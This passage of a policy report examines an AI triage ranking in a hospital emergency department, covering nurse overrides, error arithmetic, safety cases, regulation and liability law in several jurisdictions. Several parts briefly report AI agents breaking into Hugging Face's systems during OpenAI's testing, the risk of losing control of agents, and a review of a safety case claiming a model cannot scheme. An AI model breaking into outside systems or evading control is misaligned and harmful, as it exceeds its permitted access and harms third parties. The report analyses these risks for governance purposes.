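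None of this helps a nurse who sees the error but is afraid to act. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that overriding must not harm a person's career where management measures throughput. For the hospital, this means excluding time spent on paper forms from the waiting-time figures it uses to judge the shift, and promising in writing not to discipline anyone who stops the system in good faith, even if the stop proves unnecessary. If a nurse halts the ranking on a busy evening and finds nothing wrong, and the ward lead complains about the delay, the other nurses will soon hear of it and may stop trusting the promise.

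## Judging safety, control and explanation together

After its tests, the hospital has figures for how often the system is wrong, how many errors the nurses catch and how quickly their corrections reach the doctors. It needs to consider these figures together to decide whether the system and the nurses' checks are good enough to use on patients, because a faster override or a more convincing explanation can leave patients worse off if the nurse's judgement is poor.

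### How regulation connects the three

In June 2019, a Chinese government expert committee published eight principles for AI, which appear in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The committee asks for steady improvement in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability under the fifth principle, "Secure/safe and controllable". The sixth principle covers accountability and people's right to know about possible risks.

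This arrangement treats explanation mainly as a means of keeping a system safe and under control. A vendor whose product gives no reasons could argue that high reliability and a good stop button make up for this, since all three count towards the same principle. The committee set no minimum for any of them.

A Chinese industry alliance's draft pledge treats control and explanation separately. In DigiChina's *Translation* of the pledge, one article requires that people can supervise a system and promptly take it over, and another covers transparency and explainability. Article 15 of China's 2026 measures for ethics review also separates them, listing controllability, explainability and traceability as three of the six subjects that a committee must examine. For explainability, the committee checks whether the project reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and whether it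 uses effective technical methods to make the system easier to explain. For traceability, it checks whether logs record enough at each stage.

Under the 2026 measures, demonstrating the stop button doesn't answer a question about explanation. But Article 15 has no rule for weighing a vendor's weak answer on one subject against strong answers on the others, so the committee has to use its own judgement. Geopolitechs expects controllability and risk prevention to get more emphasis in practice than under Western frameworks.

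Under the risk management rules in Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the provider must consider how the requirements on transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity affect one another. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. Human oversight under Article 14 is particularly for risks that remain despite the other requirements. A provider therefore can't use human review, such as a nurse's, as an excuse for leaving errors in the model that it could have removed.

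The European approach is the most useful of these for the hospital because it covers the combined effect. Its weakness is that the provider does most of the assessment without knowing how often this hospital's nurses reject a correct ranking.

### A simple model of the combined effect

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. The system gets a share p of its rankings wrong. The nurse notices a share d of those errors and wrongly rejects a share f of the correct rankings. A share c of the nurse's interventions take effect in time.

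The nurse corrects an error only by noticing it and acting in time, so the share of all rankings that stay wrong is p(1 − dc). The nurse creates a new error by rejecting a correct ranking, if the change takes effect, which adds (1 − p)fc. The total is:

final error = p(1 − dc) + (1 − p)fc

The table applies this to 1,000 patients and a system that is wrong 4% of the time.

| Review | System errors that remain | New errors by the nurse | Total |
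|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| d = 60%, f = 5%, c = 1 | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| d = 80%, f = 1%, c = 1 | 8 | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| d = 80%, f = 1%, c = ½ | 24 | 4.8 | 28.8 |

As in the planted-error test, a nurse who catches most of the errors can still make the queue worse. Rearranging the formula shows how speed affects this:

final error = p + c[(1 − p)f − pd]

The square brackets contain the errors the nurse creates minus the errors the nurse catches, and c multiplies the difference. Faster intervention therefore helps only if the nurse catches more errors than the nurse creates. With the nurse who creates 48 errors and catches 24, a quicker override would make the hospital's patients worse off, and halving c would reduce the total from 64 to 52.

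Safety work mainly lowers p, for example through better training data or a fixed limit on where the system may place certain patients. Explanations can improve or worsen d and f. Controllability determines c, which depends on whether the button works, the nurse has the login and the change reaches the tablets. Staffing affects d, f and c, since a tired nurse notices less, makes more mistakes and acts later.

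Improving one term can also change the requirements for the others. Suppose the vendor cuts the system's error rate from 4% to 1%. The better nurse, who catches 80% of errors and rejects only 1% of correct rankings, now raises the total from 10 to 11.9. The nurse will probably also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. The hospital should therefore repeat the calculation after every large improvement to the system, and may find that the nurse should review fewer rankings.

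The model's most serious limitation is that it counts all errors equally. The nurse removes 24 system errors and creates 48 new ones, but if a system error does three times as much harm as one of the nurse's, total harm falls from 120 units to 96. With these figures, review reduces harm whenever the system's errors are on average more than twice as harmful as the nurse's.

A good catch rate can also be misleading if the missed errors are the most severe ones. Suppose 4 of the system's 40 errors are life-threatening but look routine. A nurse who catches 24 of the other 36 and none of these 4 still has a catch rate of 60%. The hospital should run the calculation separately for dangerous errors and for those that only waste a few minutes of somebody's time.

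The model also treats errors as independent, although a frozen list could rank everyone in the waiting room wrongly at once. It assumes that good and bad overrides are equally likely to take effect in time, and it leaves out the care the nurse could otherwise give during the time spent on reviews.

### When the system is more accurate than the person

In October 2026, Microsoft announced a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system works through a case in steps, deciding what to ask and which tests to order. It does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

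According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. If a physician of average accuracy replaced the system's diagnosis whenever they disagreed with it, the emergency score would fall from 80% to 47%.

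The cases were simulated, however. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the research, describes a language model that held each case file, released facts only when asked, and made up plausible results for tests the file didn't contain. The 21 physicians in that version worked alone through a text chat, on cases the journal chose because they were difficult and instructive. The researchers ask whether AI should compete with individual physicians or with a hospital's whole team. EconoTimes notes that the 2026 comparison left out specialist teams and did not measure what happened to patients.

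The use of text chat matters most for overrides, because a physician at a keyboard can't see that a patient is grey and sweating, and seeing something like that is the best reason to overrule a machine. The results are good evidence that a doctor shouldn't overrule such a system just because they read the same facts differently, but weak evidence about whether a nurse who has seen the patient should overrule it.

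The AI's advantage extends to real cases as well as simulated puzzles. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on cases that included real emergencies. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and physicians will independently assess the same patients.

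In triage, the hospital could let the nurse move any patient up freely, but require a second nurse's agreement, or a fact that the system lacked, to move one below the system's ranking. Downward moves need the stricter rule because wrongly moving a patient down is more dangerous than wrongly moving one up. This works only if upward moves are fairly rare, since each one pushes somebody else down.

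### Access, reassurance and stopping

Any control that lets the nurse change the queue also lets anyone with the nurse's password change it. If the vendor can stop the ranking remotely in every hospital it supplies, a thief with the vendor's password can do the same. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their use or output, and the Chinese committee called for controllability and resistance to tampering under the same principle.

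A stricter login would help prevent misuse but slow the nurse down. In the time budget worked out earlier, the nurse had two minutes to spare before harm occurred, and fetching a phone from a locker to read a security code could use them up. It is better to protect each command according to the damage its misuse could do. Anyone in the department should be able to stop the ranking, just as anyone on an escalator can press the emergency button. Restarting it, changing its limits or sending it commands from outside the building should require two people. An intruder could still force the department onto paper for an evening, so the hospital needs a fallback state it can tolerate even when someone triggers it deliberately.

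Explanations can make people less likely to intervene when they should. Suppose a new explanation screen makes the nurse trust the system more. The nurse now rejects only 1% of correct rankings instead of 5%, but catches only 20% of the system's errors instead of 60%. The system errors that get through double from 16 to 32 per 1,000 patients, and the torn aorta may be among them, even though total errors fall from 64 to 41.6. A vendor could truthfully advertise the lower total, so the hospital should ask for separate figures on correct rankings rejected and system errors missed.

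*When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by the small nonprofit DG Humana, describes an imaginary clerk who oversees a ranking of housing applicants. The clerk has forty minutes to review two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, with a one-line reason beside each name. The clerk may change any placement but can't see what the ranking left out. The short reasons may reassure the clerk more than they help reveal mistakes.

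Stopping the system can also do harm, but the hospital can estimate when a stop is worth the risk. Suppose paper triage misclassifies 7% of patients, the working system 4% and a faulty version 20%. During a two-hour stop at the peak, 40 patients arrive and are triaged on paper. If the alarm was false, the stop causes 40 × (7% − 4%) = 1.2 extra errors. If it was real, the stop prevents 40 × (20% − 7%) = 5.2 errors. Stopping therefore reduces errors on average if more than about 19% of alarms are real (1.2 divided by 6.4).

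On these figures, staff should stop the system even though most alarms may be false. This would change if only one nurse were available to run the paper forms, because delays would then harm patients the system had ranked correctly. Drills would give the hospital a realistic figure for its own paper triage.

### Why keep people in control if it costs accuracy

If a system ranks patients better than the nurse does, human control needs a justification other than accuracy. One justification is that patients have rights. A patient who believes the system has misjudged them should be able to tell a person who can change the result, and a right to object means little if nobody has that power.

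The objection is that patients also have a strong interest in getting the correct place in the queue. A family whose relative died after a mistaken override will hardly care that a human made the decision. This is a strong argument against routine human review, but a much weaker one against review on request. If 20 of 1,000 patients ask the nurse to look again, and the nurse wrongly changes 5% of correct rankings, the reviews create at most one new error, compared with 48 if the nurse reviews everyone.

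Legitimacy is a separate concern. An error rate can only be measured against a correct order of patients, and somebody has to decide what that order is. Medicine alone doesn't determine how much severe pain should count against a small risk of death, or whether a frightened child should go ahead of a calm adult. A public hospital has to be able to defend such choices to the people it serves. This is a good argument for giving management, and perhaps the public, control over the criteria, but it gives the nurse no reason to overrule individual rankings that follow them.

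The best argument for keeping someone able to intervene in the ranking itself is that the system may fail in ways nobody foresaw. The 4% error rate was measured on past patients, and it could rise to 30% after a software update or the arrival of a new disease. Like insurance, a person who can recognise such a failure and stop the system is worth paying for even though most years bring no need for it. This protection only works if the hospital keeps up its drills with the paper forms.

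The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached a similar conclusion about much more autonomous systems. Its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concerns AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The panel warns that ending this incident does not guarantee that people can keep such agents under control. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will remain controllable. A triage ranking is very different from an agent that can plan around its safeguards, though the hospital's appointments agent is somewhat closer to one.

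On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that low-risk uses of AI can progress faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of their developers, and they call for incident reporting and learning from near misses.

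The most useful part of this advice for the hospital is its attention to reversibility. A correction does the most good before the patient's condition worsens, so the hospital should put its extra nurse at the front desk before it pays for an end-of-shift review.

DG Humana points out that a promise to protect human agency can fail to specify whose agency. In the hospital, giving the nurse an override protects the nurse's agency, but the patient gains little without a way to ask for a second look.

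### Bringing the evidence together in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare organisations and those responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted safety cases, and AI developers have begun to.

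The hospital's safety case would start with one main claim, such as "With two nurses at the peak, this system causes less serious harm than paper triage." The hospital would then break that claim into smaller ones, each with its evidence and the facts that would undermine it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The system rarely makes dangerous errors | Error rates by age and complaint on this hospital's past cases | A new model version |
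| Nurses prevent more harm than they cause | Planted errors caught and correct rankings rejected | Tests held only during the day |
| Corrections arrive in time | Timed exercises at the evening peak | Giving the same nurse another screen |
| Stopping is tolerable | Drills with paper forms | New staff who have never used the forms |
| An investigator can find out what happened | Reruns of logged cases | Deleting logs before a complaint arrives |

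The main claim includes the staffing, so if management removes the second nurse, the argument no longer holds and someone has to redo it. Certificates alone wouldn't show this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence a developer can use, including tests, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement, records from real use and explanations of how a model works. The hospital should give the most weight to records from its own department, which the vendor can't supply before the sale.

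A safety case can also give false confidence, because its writers usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record, and the independent adviser had also failed to do its job properly. People assessing a triage system that has run for three years without a known death could easily make the same assumption.

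An outside review is one way to guard against this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue its own goals. The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its scope, the decision it was meant to support and its logic, and finally weighed the evidence and searched for counterclaims. They used a method meant to give confidence that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion.

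The hospital can apply this test to its own numbers. The earlier trial with 60 planted errors put the nurses' true catch rate between about 57% and 81%. If the system is wrong 4% of the time and the nurses reject 1% of correct rankings, even the lowest catch rate leaves only 26.8 errors per 1,000 patients, compared with 40 without review, so uncertainty about the catch rate doesn't change the decision to keep the review. But if the nurses might be rejecting 3% of correct rankings, the total could reach 46, which is more than without review, so the hospital should collect more data on wrongly rejected rankings first.

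### Who judges the safety case

An internal committee knows the department and can ask the nurses what happens at night, but it works for the organisation that wants to use the system. China's 2026 measures partly address this conflict of interest. An outside service centre may not re-examine a project that it originally reviewed. For projects on the official list, experts organised by the authorities check the first review, and the committee or centre then bases its final decision on their opinion.

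*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

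The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they may start before the companies have set the standards the auditors are supposed to check. A company that writes its own minimum standards can also make them easy to meet. The accord is still useful if the auditors get enough access to find problems and the board committee hears about those problems directly.

Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party for an annual audit. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the threshold, $3 million is less than 0.6% of annual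 revenue, so the published audit findings may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

The auditors must have shown expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They assess the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The law also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for company accounts but much less so for AI models.

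The hospital couldn't learn from any of these American audits whether its triage is safe, because they don't cover the vendor's software or the staffing at the evening peak. It could ask a triage nurse and a statistician from another hospital to review its safety case, give them the test records and let them talk to the night staff in private. They should report to the board, because otherwise the managers who bought the system would decide which of the reviewers' doubts the board hears about.

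## Deciding who pays for harm

Outside reviewers can tell the board that the evening peak needs a second nurse, but the board still has to fund the post. It is more likely to do so if the hospital must pay for the injuries that a second nurse would have prevented. Likewise, the vendor will test its updates more thoroughly if it must pay for the harm that faulty ones cause. Liability therefore supports controllability by making uncontrolled risks expensive, provided the cost falls on somebody who can reduce them.

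Compensation also matters to injured people, who may need years of care even if their accident falls into the responsibility gap. The law can make someone pay compensation without blaming them for the accident.

Insurance does not replace liability, because a company that is not liable to its victims has little to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* that insurance alone will not make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

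### Charging whoever can avoid harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should charge accidents to the party that can avoid them most cheaply. That party will then prevent the accidents that cost less to prevent than to pay for.

Suppose the hospital has a 10% chance each year of a €300,000 injury from a wrong ranking, an expected cost of €30,000 a year. The vendor could halve the risk by adding a limit to the software, at €2,000 a year for each hospital. The hospital could halve it by spending €40,000 a year on more nursing hours. Either measure would prevent €15,000 of expected harm a year, so on these figures only the software limit is worth its price.

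If the vendor pays for injuries, it will add the limit. If the hospital pays, it won't buy the nursing hours to prevent them, and it can't rewrite the software, so the risk may remain. But the hospital could offer the vendor €5,000 a year to add the limit, and both would gain. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that, if bargaining cost nothing, such deals could make it unimportant whom the law holds liable. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate one, but a small hospital probably can't, and the patient in the waiting room has no chance to negotiate.

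Which party can prevent harm at the lowest cost depends on the error. If a night nurse needs a login to override the system, the hospital can provide one for almost nothing, while the vendor can't provide one at all.

The main objection to making the party in control pay is that several parties often share control. In *Unlimited Liability*, Steep says the developer, the software vendor, the company using the tool and its employee could all be responsible, and finds no clear legal doctrine for dividing liability among them. Holding only one of them liable can leave the others with no reason to take care.

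Splitting liability equally can leave neither party with enough financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose the vendor and the hospital can each take a measure that costs €9,000 a year and prevents €15,000 of harm. If they share every loss equally, each saves only €7,500 by spending €9,000, so neither acts. If the vendor had to pay for all the harm, it would take its measure, but the hospital would still have no financial reason to take its own.

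A better rule makes one party pay unless another has failed in a specific duty. For example, the vendor could pay for injuries unless the hospital had fewer nurses on shift than the instructions required. The hospital would then spend €9,000 on staffing to avoid €15,000 of liability, and the vendor would spend €9,000 to reduce the losses it would still have to cover. But a court would have to find out how many nurses were on shift, which makes the case slower and more expensive.

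### Control as a ground of liability in French law

French courts used control to decide who pays for harm long before anyone sold AI. Article 1242 of the Civil Code, as it is now numbered, makes people liable for damage caused by things in their custody. In the 1930 *Jand'heur* case, in which a lorry had injured a girl, the Court of Cassation held that a custodian can't escape this liability by proving the absence of fault, which made it very important to identify the custodian.

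The court answered that question in the *Franck* case on 2 December 1941. Dr Franck had lent his car to his son. A thief stole the car and fatally hit a postman, whose family sued Franck as the car's owner. The court held that the theft had deprived Franck of the car's "use, direction and control", so he no longer had custody and the presumption of liability did not apply to him.

This was fair to Franck but hard on the victim's family, because nobody had identified the thief. A rule that holds only the person in control liable can leave injured people with no one to compensate them. France addressed this separately ten years later by creating a guarantee fund for victims of unidentified or uninsured drivers.

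In *Franck*, the court assumed that one person controls the whole thing. In 1946 the jurist Berthold Goldman proposed separating custody of a thing's structure (its internal make-up) from custody of its behaviour (how someone uses it). The Court of Cassation moved in this direction in 1956, in a case about exploded oxygen cylinders. It told the lower court to examine whether the company holding the cylinders actually had the power to control what was inside them. A haulier can choose the route and tie the cylinders down, but can't inspect the metal from within.

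The division resembles the one between provider and deployer. The vendor would have custody of the ranking's structure, including the model and its instructions. The hospital would have custody of the ranking's behaviour, including where and when staff rely on it. The nurse usually wouldn't have custody of either, because French courts generally don't treat employees as custodians of things they use under their employer's direction.

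The comparison also has weak points. The vendor can change the ranking overnight, whereas a manufacturer can't change a cylinder that has left the factory. It can be hard to tell structure from behaviour. If the hospital's form has room only for "back pain" and the model then ranks the patient too low, both the form and the model have contributed. French courts have mostly limited the division to things that can cause damage by their own force, such as exploding bottles, and lawyers disagree about whether software is a "thing". France also has special rules for medical accidents, so a French patient would probably not rely on custody. The old cases remain useful for asking who had the power to prevent a particular kind of failure.

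### What careful use requires

Under fault liability, much depends on what counts as reasonable care. In England, the UK Jurisdictional Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, has published a statement on how existing law deals with harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) uses the example of a patient harmed because a doctor relied on an AI diagnosis. If no contract covers the loss, negligence remains the main route to compensation. The firm expects courts to ask whether testing and safeguards were adequate and whether anyone monitored the risks. Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, advises businesses to attend to record-keeping and oversight for the same reason.

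English courts have long judged medical staff by what a responsible body of their profession would accept, provided that opinion has a logical basis. A court would therefore compare the nurse with a competent triage nurse who had the same thirty seconds and the same screen. It would probably be negligent to confirm a ranking while a grey, sweating patient complains of a tearing pain, but probably not to miss the same emergency when the form says only "back pain".

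The studies of radiologists and other reviewers make it harder to blame the nurse. If most competent people miss this kind of error, missing it is weak evidence of carelessness. That protects the nurse but may leave the patient without compensation, unless someone else was at fault.

The hospital is more likely to be liable. In the invented test, nurses caught far fewer planted errors late in the shift. If managers have seen those results and still leave the night shift alone with the ranking, they will find it hard to claim that they couldn't have known of the risk. Skipping the test would not be safer, because using such a system without testing how staff handle it may itself be negligent.

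A hospital can also be liable for mistakes by staff who make no medical decisions. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would have to wait up to four or five hours, although a triage nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left, collapsed at home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give patients misleading information about waiting times. If a waiting-room screen showed each patient's expected wait based on the ranking, a frozen list could mislead patients in the same way.

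### Product liability in the European Union

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), the patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the vendor was careless. The Directive's rules on evidence make defectiveness and causation somewhat easier to prove. It expressly counts software as a product, which was uncertain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

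A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong ranking is not enough to make a triage system defective, because no triage method is always right. A court would consider how the vendor presented the system, how people could foreseeably use it, what other products it would be connected to, and what safety rules applied. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court would also consider any failure to do so. A triage system arguably has that purpose, since it exists to keep urgent patients from waiting too long.

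The vendor can be liable as the manufacturer. The developer of the underlying model is also liable if its model was defective, made the ranking defective, and was added to the product with the vendor's authorisation. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, from a company that stored and dispatched the product. A distributor is liable if it can't name one of these parties or its own supplier within a month of being asked.

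The hospital isn't on this list as long as it only uses the system. It would be added if it substantially modified the ranking outside the vendor's control and put it into service, or if it developed its own. Reconnecting the software so that children are ranked by a system built for adults could be enough. "Putting into service" means first use in the course of a commercial activity, so a public hospital might argue that the rule doesn't apply to it.

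Under the older law, liability depended mostly on the product's condition when it left the factory. The Directive adds the concept of the "manufacturer's control", which can continue after the sale. A manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to an update, a modification or the addition of a component, or if it is merely able to supply updates. A vendor with a remote connection to the hospital's server therefore remains in control even in a year when it changes nothing.

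A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The Directive removes that defence for defects caused by software, by an update, by the lack of an update needed for safety, or by a substantial modification, provided they are within the manufacturer's control. If a vendor installs a new version that starts to miss torn aortas, it can't defend itself by showing that the version it sold three years ago didn't have this defect. The vendor also risks liability if it learns that the old version misplaces toddlers and doesn't fix it. But releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

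A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For a vendor that keeps control, that time includes the period after the sale, so the vendor can't ignore research published since then. The model's developer has a defence if the fault lies in the vendor's design of the product or in instructions the vendor gave it. For example, the developer can use this defence if the model handles back pain well but the vendor prompted it to ignore free text.

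The vendor can't use the nurse's mistake to reduce what it owes the patient, because under Article 13 a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce liability when the product was also defective. The patient's own fault may reduce it. Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. An on-screen "Always verify" therefore can't work as a disclaimer, though it may affect how safe people can expect the ranking to be.

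The Directive applies to products marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, corrected in May 2026, was "after 9 December". The old directive covered only products marketed before that date, so neither directive would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. A product already on sale stays under the old rules, at least until somebody modifies it substantially, so the hospital should record exactly when its system went on the market.

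Each member state has to put the Directive into its own law by 9 December. If a country is late, a patient generally can't sue a private vendor on the basis of the Directive alone. National laws will also differ in some ways. Countries decide whether patients can recover for pain and suffering, and they may keep existing rules that deny manufacturers the defence that a defect could not have been discovered. Finland and Luxembourg had such rules under the old directive. A hospital group working in several countries therefore has to check each country's law.

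### Vietnam charges the deployer

Under Article 29(1) of Vietnam's AI law, as translated by Viet Nam News, anyone who breaks the rules and causes damage must pay compensation under civil law. Article 29(2) covers damage that occurs even though people managed, operated and used a high-risk system in accordance with the regulations. The deployer must then compensate the injured person, and can ask the provider or developer for reimbursement only if they have an agreement to that effect.

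A hospital in Hanoi that bought a properly classified system, trained its nurses and followed every instruction would still owe a harmed patient full compensation. Holding the hospital liable is simple for the patient, who knows which hospital treated them and may never have heard of the vendor. It works less well as a way to reduce risk, because the hospital can add nurses or stop using the system but can't retrain the model. The vendor bears the cost only if the hospital had enough bargaining power to get a reimbursement clause.

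Under Article 29(3), the deployer owes nothing if the damage was entirely due to the injured person's intentional fault, or if it occurred through force majeure or in an emergency situation, unless another law provides otherwise. The second exception is unlikely to cover everything an emergency department does. Its wording closely follows Article 601 of Vietnam's Civil Code, which imposes strict liability for sources of extreme danger such as motor vehicles and power lines. In the Civil Code, an emergency means a situation in which someone could avoid a greater harm only by causing a smaller one. A busy evening would not meet that definition, though cutting power to the ranking server to put out a fire might.

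The exceptions don't cover a defect that nobody could have discovered, or a careful review by the nurse. The hospital is therefore liable even for errors that nobody could have known about, whereas the EU's Directive doesn't normally hold the company that built the system liable for them.

Providers and deployers of healthcare AI systems already in operation when the law took effect have until September 2027 to comply. The transitional article doesn't cover compensation, so a hospital may still owe it for harm caused before then.

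### The European debate

The European Parliament once favoured something close to the Vietnamese rule, but with more attention to the vendor. In a resolution of 20 October 2020, it proposed a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. Operators could not avoid liability by showing that they had been diligent or that the system's autonomous behaviour caused the harm. Only force majeure would excuse them.

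The proposal defined operators by their control over the risk of running the system. A frontend operator has some of this control and benefits from the system's operation. A backend operator also has some, because it continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. In the example, the hospital would have been the frontend operator and the vendor the backend operator, and the patient could have claimed the whole sum from either. The proposal would have capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million and required operators to have insurance.

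The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 kept national fault rules and mainly made fault easier to prove. Victims would have received nothing under it if everyone had been careful. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. In July 2025 Andrea Bertolini argued, in a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, that the directive would have achieved little. He recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator whom victims could easily identify.

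AI agents that attacked outside companies during tests revived the question of who pays for harm in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the governance of advanced AI. Uuk named Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, who had led the Parliament's 2020 proposal, among the members of the Parliament who see gaps in the law. They worry that the law does not fully protect individuals or European businesses when large AI companies run experiments that can cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents.

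The critics seem right about compensation, at least for harm during testing. The new Directive compensates only natural persons, so a company whose servers an agent has broken into can't claim under it. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which may well be true of a model under evaluation. The AI Act lets authorities fine a developer, but a fine doesn't compensate the victim, who would have to rely on national fault law.

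In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability and redress as the ninth of its ten gaps. It thinks several approaches may be necessary, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm and a digital rights framework with remedies, but warns that each has limits on its own. Whether a duty to prevent harm would help the patient depends on how Parliament writes it. If only a regulator can enforce it, a developer might pay a large penalty while the family receives nothing. If injured people can sue for a breach, the duty becomes a form of fault liability, with a more precise standard than ordinary negligence.

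### For and against strict liability

American supporters of strict liability are mostly concerned with larger harms than a wrong place in a queue. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) starts from the rule for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting with explosives. Whoever carries them out pays for the harm, however careful they were, because care can't remove the danger. Porcaro thinks advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate. He cites reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. A court could spend years considering whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, even though Hugging Face had no say in them.

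The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect, because the design, training and safety choices behind a model are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". The institute also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies, which can hardly test or repair the underlying model. Its model legislation would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm those systems cause.

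That complaint about contracts fits the triage vendor's position well, even though the bill wouldn't cover any injured patients. A small vendor that rents a model may have signed away any claim against the developer, and would then pay for faults it can't see.

Opponents of strict liability don't usually deny that it would make companies more careful. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) accepts that it could reduce risk where fault is hard to prove. But he argues that it leaves potential victims worse off if their cost of insuring against injury rises dramatically and the gain in safety is smaller than that increase. His argument is strongest where potential victims are also the customers. It is weaker for emergency patients, who don't buy the ranking system, though they may pay for it indirectly through taxes or premiums.

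Another objection is that strict liability for AI can favour a more dangerous alternative that remains under fault liability. In the earlier example, paper triage misplaced 70 of 1,000 patients and the AI system misplaced 40. Suppose that every error is equally harmful and that courts find fault in one paper error out of ten. Under strict liability for AI alone, the hospital would pay for 40 errors with the system but only 7 on paper, so it would save money by returning to paper even though paper misplaces more patients.

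This is a serious problem for a rule like Vietnam's, which applies to AI but leaves ordinary medical errors to ordinary law. It is much less serious for a rule that makes the vendor pay for defects, since a ranking that performs as well as people are entitled to expect isn't defective. It hardly affects Porcaro's argument, because companies that test hacking agents aren't replacing an older, riskier way of hacking.

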